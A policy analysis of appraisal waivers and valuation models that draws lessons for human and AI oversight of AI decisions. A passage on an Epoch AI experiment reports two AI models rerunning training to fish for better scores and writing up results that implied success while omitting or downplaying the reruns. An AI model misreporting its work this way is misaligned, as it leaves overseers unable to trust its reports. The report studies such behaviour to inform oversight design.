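The FHFA justified the expansion mainly by the savings for first-time and lower-income buyers. The agency estimated that waivers had saved borrowers about $2.5 billion in appraisal fees since 2020, Peck reports. Lyle Radke of Fannie Mae said the change was incremental and that the company had no target for the number of waiver offers. In the year before the announcement, about half of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought had LTVs of 80% or less, according to AEI data, but only about 14% of purchases got a waiver. The model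 was therefore rejecting many loans that met the LTV limit.

The best argument for the higher limit is that LTV doesn't measure how hard a home is to value. Peck describes a house in a uniform development, with four similar sales nearby and an appraisal from 18 months ago. If the model's FSD for that house is 5%, a loan for 90% of its estimate has about a 1.3% chance of exceeding the home's value. An 80% loan on a home with an FSD of 11.25% has the same chance. A strict 80% limit would reject the first loan and accept the second, even though they are equally risky by this measure.

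This argument works only if the model can identify the homes it values badly. An unrecorded leak increases the true error without changing the FSD, and the 90% loan has much less equity to absorb it. Calabria is therefore right that the old limit was a useful, if crude, safeguard. The FHFA could answer most of his objection by publishing the waiver models' error rates at each LTV, as well as the fees borrowers saved.

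### The 2026 executive order

Section 6 of Trump's Executive Order 14393, of March 13, 2026, tells six agency heads to consider going further, with wider use of models, lighter requirements for low-risk loans, simpler qualifications for appraisers, and clear deadlines for appraisals.

The order does not change any appraisal rule by itself. It uses the words "shall consider" and sets no deadline for the appraisal changes. It is also more cautious about risk than critics might expect. Its examples of low-risk loans are small loans and refinances with low LTVs, where a wrong value is least likely to cause a loss. They do not include purchases with small down payments.

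Another section asks regulators to consider discouraging fines for violations of consumer financial laws unless a company acted willfully, knowingly or recklessly. If they applied that policy to the AVM rule, a lender that neglected to test its model might expect a chance to correct the problem instead of a fine.

### A dispute over $625,000

On August 3 the American Bankers Association (ABA) and two other groups asked bank regulators to raise the appraisal threshold from $400,000 to $625,000 and adjust it every year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026). With 20% down, a buyer could then get a bank loan on a home worth up to $781,250 without an appraisal. The ICBA (2026), which represents community banks and joined the request, says lenders would still need an evaluation.

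The appraisers' letter of September 1 opposes an increase to $650,000, which it describes as a rise of 62.5%. The $650,000 figure appears to be a mistake, since both the ABA and the ICBA give $625,000, a rise of 56%. The error barely affects the letter's argument that regulators should first find out what happened to the loans exempted by the 2019 increase. That seems reasonable, because regulators have had seven years to collect the evidence.

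The banks are also right that house prices have risen by roughly half since 2019, so most of the proposed increase in the threshold would only make up for higher prices. But that supports indexing the threshold from its 2019 level without showing that the 2019 level was right.

The groups also want banks to be able to use automated tools for the main review of an appraisal without asking their regulator first, a less prominent proposal that may matter more. The ICBA says banks would still need to validate the tools and manage their risks. The banks also want regulators to bring the 2010 appraisal guidelines into line with the new guidance on models. If regulators agreed to both, an appraiser would still visit the home, but software might be the main check on the appraiser. The AVM rule's five standards would not apply to that software, because the rule excludes models that only review finished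 appraisals.

The bank groups also want to revisit the $1 million loan limit above which an appraiser must be state-certified, not just licensed. The appraisers oppose this too, arguing that higher house prices do not make an expensive home easier to value.

Regulators have done little in public so far. In the second quarter of 2026, the Appraisal Institute said they were only beginning to turn the order into proposals. In May, the ICBA supported the CFPB's work on the order, but no agency seems to have formally proposed a higher threshold by early December. The new guidance on models came out five weeks after the order and uses the $30 billion figure that the order uses to describe community banks. But the regulators attribute the guidance to supervisory experience and industry feedback, so the order may not have caused it.

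### Loans that still require a visit

In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress required an appraiser to go inside the house for higher-priced mortgages. According to National Mortgage News' *Feds raise appraisal exemption for higher-priced mortgages*, a first mortgage counts as higher-priced if its annual percentage rate is at least 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark for borrowers with good credit. If the benchmark is 6%, the rule starts at 7.5%. The margin is 2.5 points for jumbo loans and 3.5 points for second mortgages.

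Very small higher-priced mortgages are exempt from the appraisal requirement. Newsroom America's *US Regulators Raise 2027 Appraisal Exemption Threshold for Higher-Priced Mortgages to $35,500* (2026) reports that the limit will rise from $34,200 on January 1, 2027, in line with consumer prices. The new limit is less than a tenth of the $400,000 threshold for ordinary bank loans.

A much larger exemption covers "qualified mortgages", which meet federal standards meant to ensure that borrowers can repay. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mostly buy these loans, so the visit requirement rarely prevents a waiver. It mainly protects people whose loans are costly and don't meet those standards. The same rules require a second appraisal, by a different appraiser, for some homes that the seller bought within the past six months and is reselling at a much higher price. This requirement is a direct response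 to fraudulent flips, and is one of the few cases in which the law requires two human opinions.

### Whether a model may stand alone in Europe

European Union rules keep a person responsible for valuing a home when a bank makes a mortgage. The EU's 2014 mortgage directive calls for competent valuers who are independent enough of the lending decision to be objective. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on making and monitoring loans, an independent valuer should visit the property. But for homes in well-developed markets, the valuer may instead work from a desk and use a statistical model as support.

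The EU's revised capital rules, which began to apply in 2025, let a bank use a model for the valuation itself if its supervisor approves. The model must be specific to the type of property and the location, and the bank must regularly test it against real sale prices. A valuer remains responsible for the result. These conditions are more specific than the American standards, but they do not set a maximum error either.

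A bank that followed these rules probably could not lend on an American-style waiver, in which the contract price passes a hidden test and no valuer is responsible for it. But lenders in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, commonly rely on an AVM alone for lower-risk remortgages.

RICS, a London-based professional body for surveyors and valuers, recommends that American regulators learn from international valuation standards, which allow automated models "within a structure of professional accountability". RICS has an interest in this recommendation because its members would do much of the work. The protection this arrangement offers depends on how thoroughly the valuer checks the model's estimate. A valuer who compares it with recent sales and current photographs could catch errors in the data, but one with five minutes for each home will probably approve almost everything, much as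 American appraisers confirm most contract prices.

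## What carries over to the oversight of AI in other decisions?

People who review AI output, like appraisers, tend to agree with an answer once they have seen it. Experiments in medicine and programming show this clearly. Experiments in lending show that a person can still improve on a good model, mostly by using information the model does not have. Many of these studies assigned people or cases at random, so they avoid the selection problem in the waiver studies.

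### Loan officers and algorithms

*Rise of the Machines*, an experiment on car loans, found that an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by people and had 6.8% lower default rates. The human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but they did worse on riskier and more complex loans and near approval thresholds where their own interests could conflict with the lender's. Appraisers have a similar problem at the loan-to-value steps, where low values cause the most trouble and appraisers report the fewest of them.

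This result raises doubts about the usual plan of giving easy cases to the model and hard ones to people, which is how appraisal waivers work. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) offers some evidence on when that plan makes sense. The study covered 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses on credit and use a neural network's scores to decide how much credit to allow. A randomly chosen half of the firms got a slider to adjust the recommended credit line.

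The firms with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' credit risk improved relative to the other group's. But all of the improvement came from private customers with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For customers the model had more data on, the extra discretion made no measurable difference. Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, the extra discretion made credit risk worse, though it also brought in more orders. The experiment lasted only a few months, and it compared more discretion with less, because the firms without a slider could still deviate somewhat from the recommendations.

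The two experiments are consistent if cases can be hard for different reasons. Some require weighing a lot of information, which algorithms do well. Others lack a crucial fact that someone has to go and find. Visiting a house can reveal an unrecorded leak, but it won't turn up comparable sales if there are none nearby.

Other studies also suggest that people can contribute information an AI lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which used data from a company that lends to small businesses, found that loan officers increased the profit from an AI's recommendations more when they used soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a database. They increased it less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving radiologists AI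 predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them background information about the patient did.

The best result for a human and an algorithm working together comes from Lu and Zhang's field experiment at a microloan company in Asia, described in *1 + 1 > 2?*. Loan officers saw either 12 facts about each applicant or about 70, which included phone use and online shopping. The default rates below are from W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), and all but the first are for the larger set of facts.

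| Who decided | Default rate |
| --- | --- |
| The company before it used AI | 12.8% |
| Loan officers alone | 10.6% |
| AI alone | 5.2% |
| Loan officers who saw the AI's recommendation and its reasons | 3.1% |

Loans approved by officers who saw the AI's reasons had 21 fewer defaults per 1,000 than loans approved by the AI alone. But default rates count only approved borrowers, so a lender can also lower them by rejecting more applicants, including some who would have repaid.

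*The Power of Disagreement*, another field experiment on loan applications, also found that people and an algorithm together beat either alone. Its co-author Tian Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a few well-chosen corrections, mainly approving good applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but it helped them disagree in the right cases, typically when the reasons contradicted each other.

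Suppose an algorithm gets 95 of 100 decisions right. An officer who overrides four decisions and is right about three of them leaves three errors instead of five. An officer who overrides 20 at random fixes one error on average and creates 19, leaving 23. If all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct, which is hard to achieve when the model is accurate.

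### When the AI is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues tested how reviewers respond to a wrong answer. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
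| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Appraisers who know the contract price have a commercial reason to agree with it. These radiologists had no such reason, so removing a reviewer's stake in the outcome may not be enough to make the review independent. The study was small, and the AI was simulated. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time is also unusual, though rarer errors could be even harder to catch because reviewers have less reason to look for them.

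Training did not prevent AI errors from misleading physicians in a trial that NEJM Clinician summarizes. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI before they worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who were given ChatGPT answers containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but the trial measured how doctors respond to plausible mistakes, which newer models can still make.

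Programmers have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some found evidence of it but misread it. A lender would therefore learn very little about the quality of its reviews from how confident its reviewers are.

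Some reviewers are less easily swayed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American college. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. Switching models could raise or lower an applicant's score, but it made little difference to the officers' decisions. The officers had the whole application in front of them and did not have to justify departing from the score. However, ignoring the score completely would have produced the same result, so the experiment shows that the officers were independent of the model but doesn't show whether they could catch its mistakes.

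The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. That seems a fair reading of these studies, so a company cannot assume its own reviewers will behave like the admissions officers.

### Removing one reader out of two

The closest thing to a proper trial of an appraisal waiver is a study of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that routine or to one in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read the images. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first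 Lancet study shows*. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also helped radiologists spot possible cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so screening with AI narrowly passed. It caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and produced no more false alarms. Radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

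Like Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Swedish program let a model choose which cases needed less human attention. But it tested the change on a random half of the women and waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. It also kept at least one radiologist on every case, so the trial is good evidence for removing a second reader but much weaker evidence for removing the only human reviewer, as a plain appraisal waiver does.

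### Does a human reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Many laws rely on human review as a safeguard, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such rules fail to protect people because reviewers are bad at judging an algorithm's output and deciding when to override it. Police have followed incorrect advice from algorithms even when their job was to oversee those algorithms, and judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail. Green argues that the rules also do harm, because they let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm by promising that someone will check it. The agency and the vendor can then blame the reviewer when the algorithm goes wrong.

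The housing record supports much of this. A signed appraisal made a price look independently checked, when the appraiser had usually read the contract and confirmed the contract price.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank that suggests how the false reassurance might work. Customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. The banker's changes did not affect the average quality of the advice, but customers still followed it more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially on risky investments. They followed it just as closely when it was labelled as coming from a human, with no mention of AI, so they were probably not responding to the combination of two kinds of expertise. A further online experiment suggested that emotional trust explained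 the effect.

The customers made more money by following the advice because it was good, but the same trust in bad advice would have cost them money. The experiment is the best direct evidence for Green's second step, although it concerned private investments and Green was writing about governments.

Nobody seems to have answered Green point by point. The best reply is that the first step of Green's argument is too general. Green's own paper cites a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool. In the microloan experiment, once loan officers could see the AI's reasons, they improved on its performance, even though it was already much better than they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organizational design. It argues that approving every decision turns into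 rubber-stamping as the volume grows, so the decisions with the highest stakes should get the closest review.

A reviewer can also be useful without catching many errors. An appraiser, for example, leaves a file that others can inspect and gives the borrower someone to ask for a reconsideration of the value.

Green's alternative is compatible with most of this. Before institutions adopt an algorithm, he wants them to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who has to prove what. The evidence from radiologists, appraisers and programmers supports Green's view that the burden of proof should fall on whoever relies on the reviewer. Under the AI Act, overseers are supposed to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, but the results from the 44 trained physicians suggest that awareness alone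 will not help much.

### When another AI does the checking

If people are slow and tend to agree with what they see, one alternative is to have a second AI check the first. *FINCH* (2025) measures how well this works on 172 finance and accounting jobs, many taken from the spreadsheets and emails of the energy company Enron. A typical job might involve importing data, repairing formulas and writing up the result. Human experts graded each AI agent's work as a pass or a fail, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, graded the same work separately.

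| | GPT 5.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs that the human graders passed | 38.4% | 25.0% |
| Jobs that the AI judge passed | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Jobs on which they agreed | 82.1% | 90.2% |
| Share of the AI judge's passes that the humans also passed | 73.6% | 76.0% |

Most of the 82% to 90% agreement between the AI judge and the human graders came from bad work that both rejected. A judge that failed every job would have agreed with the humans on 75% of Claude's work. Someone who relies on approvals needs the last row, which shows that the human graders would have failed 26 of every 100 GPT jobs that the AI judge approved, and 24 of every 100 Claude jobs it approved.

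The judge was still useful. Without any check, 62 of every 100 jobs by GPT and 75 of every 100 by Claude would have failed. The judge approved about 18% of GPT's bad jobs and 9% of Claude's. It showed no sign of favoring GPT, which shares its developer, OpenAI, since it was slightly more generous to Claude.

The share of bad approvals depends heavily on how often the agent does the job right. Suppose a newer agent gets 90 of 100 jobs right, and the judge still passes 83% of good work and 18% of bad work. The judge will approve about 75 good jobs and 2 bad ones, so only 2 or 3 of every 100 approvals will be bad. This assumes that a better agent's remaining mistakes are as easy to spot as those of the older agents, which seems doubtful. The agents in the benchmark are also about a year old, so 24 to 26 bad approvals per 100 should not be taken as a current error rate.

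The test was easier than real work in one respect, because the judge could compare each answer with a correct one, which a company that needed the agent would not have. But some of the disagreements were the humans' fault. The AI judge caught cases where an agent had replaced formulas with fixed numbers, which the humans sometimes missed because the change is hard to see on a screen.

A second AI judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second appraiser who has read the contract adds little for the same reason. If the second judge passed exactly the same bad work, all 26 of GPT's failures would remain.

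### When the AI writes its own report

The Finch judge looked at the agents' finished spreadsheets. In research, a reviewer often starts from the agent's own account of what it did, which gives the agent much more influence over the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

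The model Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and the model Fable achieved no real gain, but both write-ups implied success. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the better scores, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also made existing ideas look new.

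Repeated runs can make a useless method look good. If its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A reviewer who sees only the best score cannot tell this gain from a real improvement.

Appraisers did something similar when they weighted comparable sales toward the contract price. Most statements in the models' write-ups could likewise be accurate, and the problem was the choice of what to include. Epoch's researchers found the reruns by checking each result and reading the transcripts. That work reduces the time saved by using an AI researcher.

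Reviewers who know the subject independently are harder to impress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that agents spent six days on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. These reviewers had formed their own views by working on the same questions, much as an appraiser who has not seen the contract forms an independent view of the home. Few companies will have such a reviewer for each task they give to an agent.

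### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a kind of check that home valuation lacks. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive the accompanying explanation is. If the proof passes, the theorem as written is true, and a human reader would add almost nothing to that certainty.

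Someone still has to check that the formal theorem means what people think it means. A theorem about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is easy to prove, because there are no such numbers. A mistake like this can be hard to spot among dozens of technical definitions. But reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, so the proof checker leaves people only the part that a computer cannot do.

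Removing the human reader of a proof may cause a greater loss in understanding. Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn why a result is true and to find ideas they can use elsewhere, and a certificate of correctness provides neither. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI-written work at AI companies could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts, and that approving such work without understanding it is meaningless.

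That last claim is too strong for a formal proof, where approval means something even if nobody understands the argument. It is more convincing for ordinary software and research, where work can pass the available tests without doing what its users want. Home values are even harder to check, because the only test is a sale, which may be years away and depends partly on luck.

### How far the comparison with housing goes

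The experience with waivers should carry over best to systems in which a model chooses which cases get a human review, since the problems with waivers aren't specific to housing. The cases that skip review will usually have a good record, partly because the model picked the easy ones. The remaining checks may share the model's errors if they use the same data, and mistakes may go unnoticed for years. An organization can also drop the reviewer without deciding who will pay for the reviewer's share of the errors.

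The comparison is weaker for most other uses of AI because they lack some of housing's advantages. A home eventually sells, and its price gives a rough but independent measure of whether the valuation was right. Researchers also have decades of appraisals to compare with the models. Legal memos, hiring decisions and research often lack any similar measure or record. Without a record of how well people did the job before, no one can tell whether the AI does it worse.

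Home valuation models also change slowly compared with AI agents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities AI models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, in a report from the evaluation group METR titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The difference between Freddie Mac's loans with appraisals and those with appraisal waivers took about 50 months to emerge. If a company waited that long for evidence about an AI agent, the evidence would arrive years after it had stopped using the model.

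Agents also act faster. A mortgage takes weeks to close, which leaves time for someone to notice a problem. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. A monthly review would come after about 600 errors, and later decisions may already depend on them.

A waiver model is used to answer one question about one kind of asset, so a lender can measure its errors and set a limit for each loan-to-value ratio. An AI agent may write code, send emails and make payments, and a good record at one of these tasks is weak evidence of how well it does the others. The new guidance on models for American banks excludes agentic AI.

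The largest difference between valuation models and AI agents is that an agent can influence its own review. A valuation model may be wrong about a house, but it does not choose which facts to show the lender. The people who try to game the model are those who want a loan, and lenders know who they are. In Epoch's experiment, the system under review itself inflated the results. Housing data therefore probably understate how hard it will be to replace human reviewers of capable agents.

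### Questions to ask before removing a review

Anyone planning to remove a human review can use these findings to ask more specific questions than whether to keep a person involved.

- What can the reviewer find out that the model cannot? Costello and colleagues found that discretion helped only with customers about whom there was little public information. If the reviewer sees the same data as the model, better data may be worth more than the reviewer.
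- Does the reviewer form an opinion before seeing the model's? Even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Having people work through every case first would remove most of the savings, but they could do it for a random sample.
- What happens to reviewers who object? Human underwriters did worst near the thresholds where their interests conflicted with the lender's. A company should count objections separately for the cases in which an objection would be most inconvenient.
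- How much of the approved work is bad, and how much good work gets blocked? Finch shows why overall agreement does not answer the first part. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which tested human approval of AI-run social science over 280 runs, sensibly counts stopping a flawed project as a success. By that measure alone, though, a reviewer who stopped everything would have a perfect record.
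- Can the checker see the failed attempts? Epoch's researchers needed the transcripts to find the repeated runs. Mortgage lenders have the same problem with loans that someone resubmits until the system offers a waiver. The log should record every attempt, and neither the agent nor the person who benefits should be able to edit it.
- Will a random sample of cases keep the old review, and for how long? The Swedish trial needed two years of follow-up because missed cancers take time to appear. The sample should last at least as long as a typical error takes to come to light, and should start again after a major change to the model.
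- Who pays for an error that passes every check? A lender that uses a waiver is released from its promise on the home's value, so it has less reason to look for problems. Whoever decides how much error to tolerate should bear a good part of the cost, and the person affected should know how to challenge the decision.
- Could the reviewers come back? Ending appraisal waivers would require 39% more appraisals from a shrinking profession. Skills can fade even when the staff remain. Medical Economics reports that this has already happened to endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. A plan to bring people back in an emergency therefore needs enough of them doing the work regularly in the meantime.
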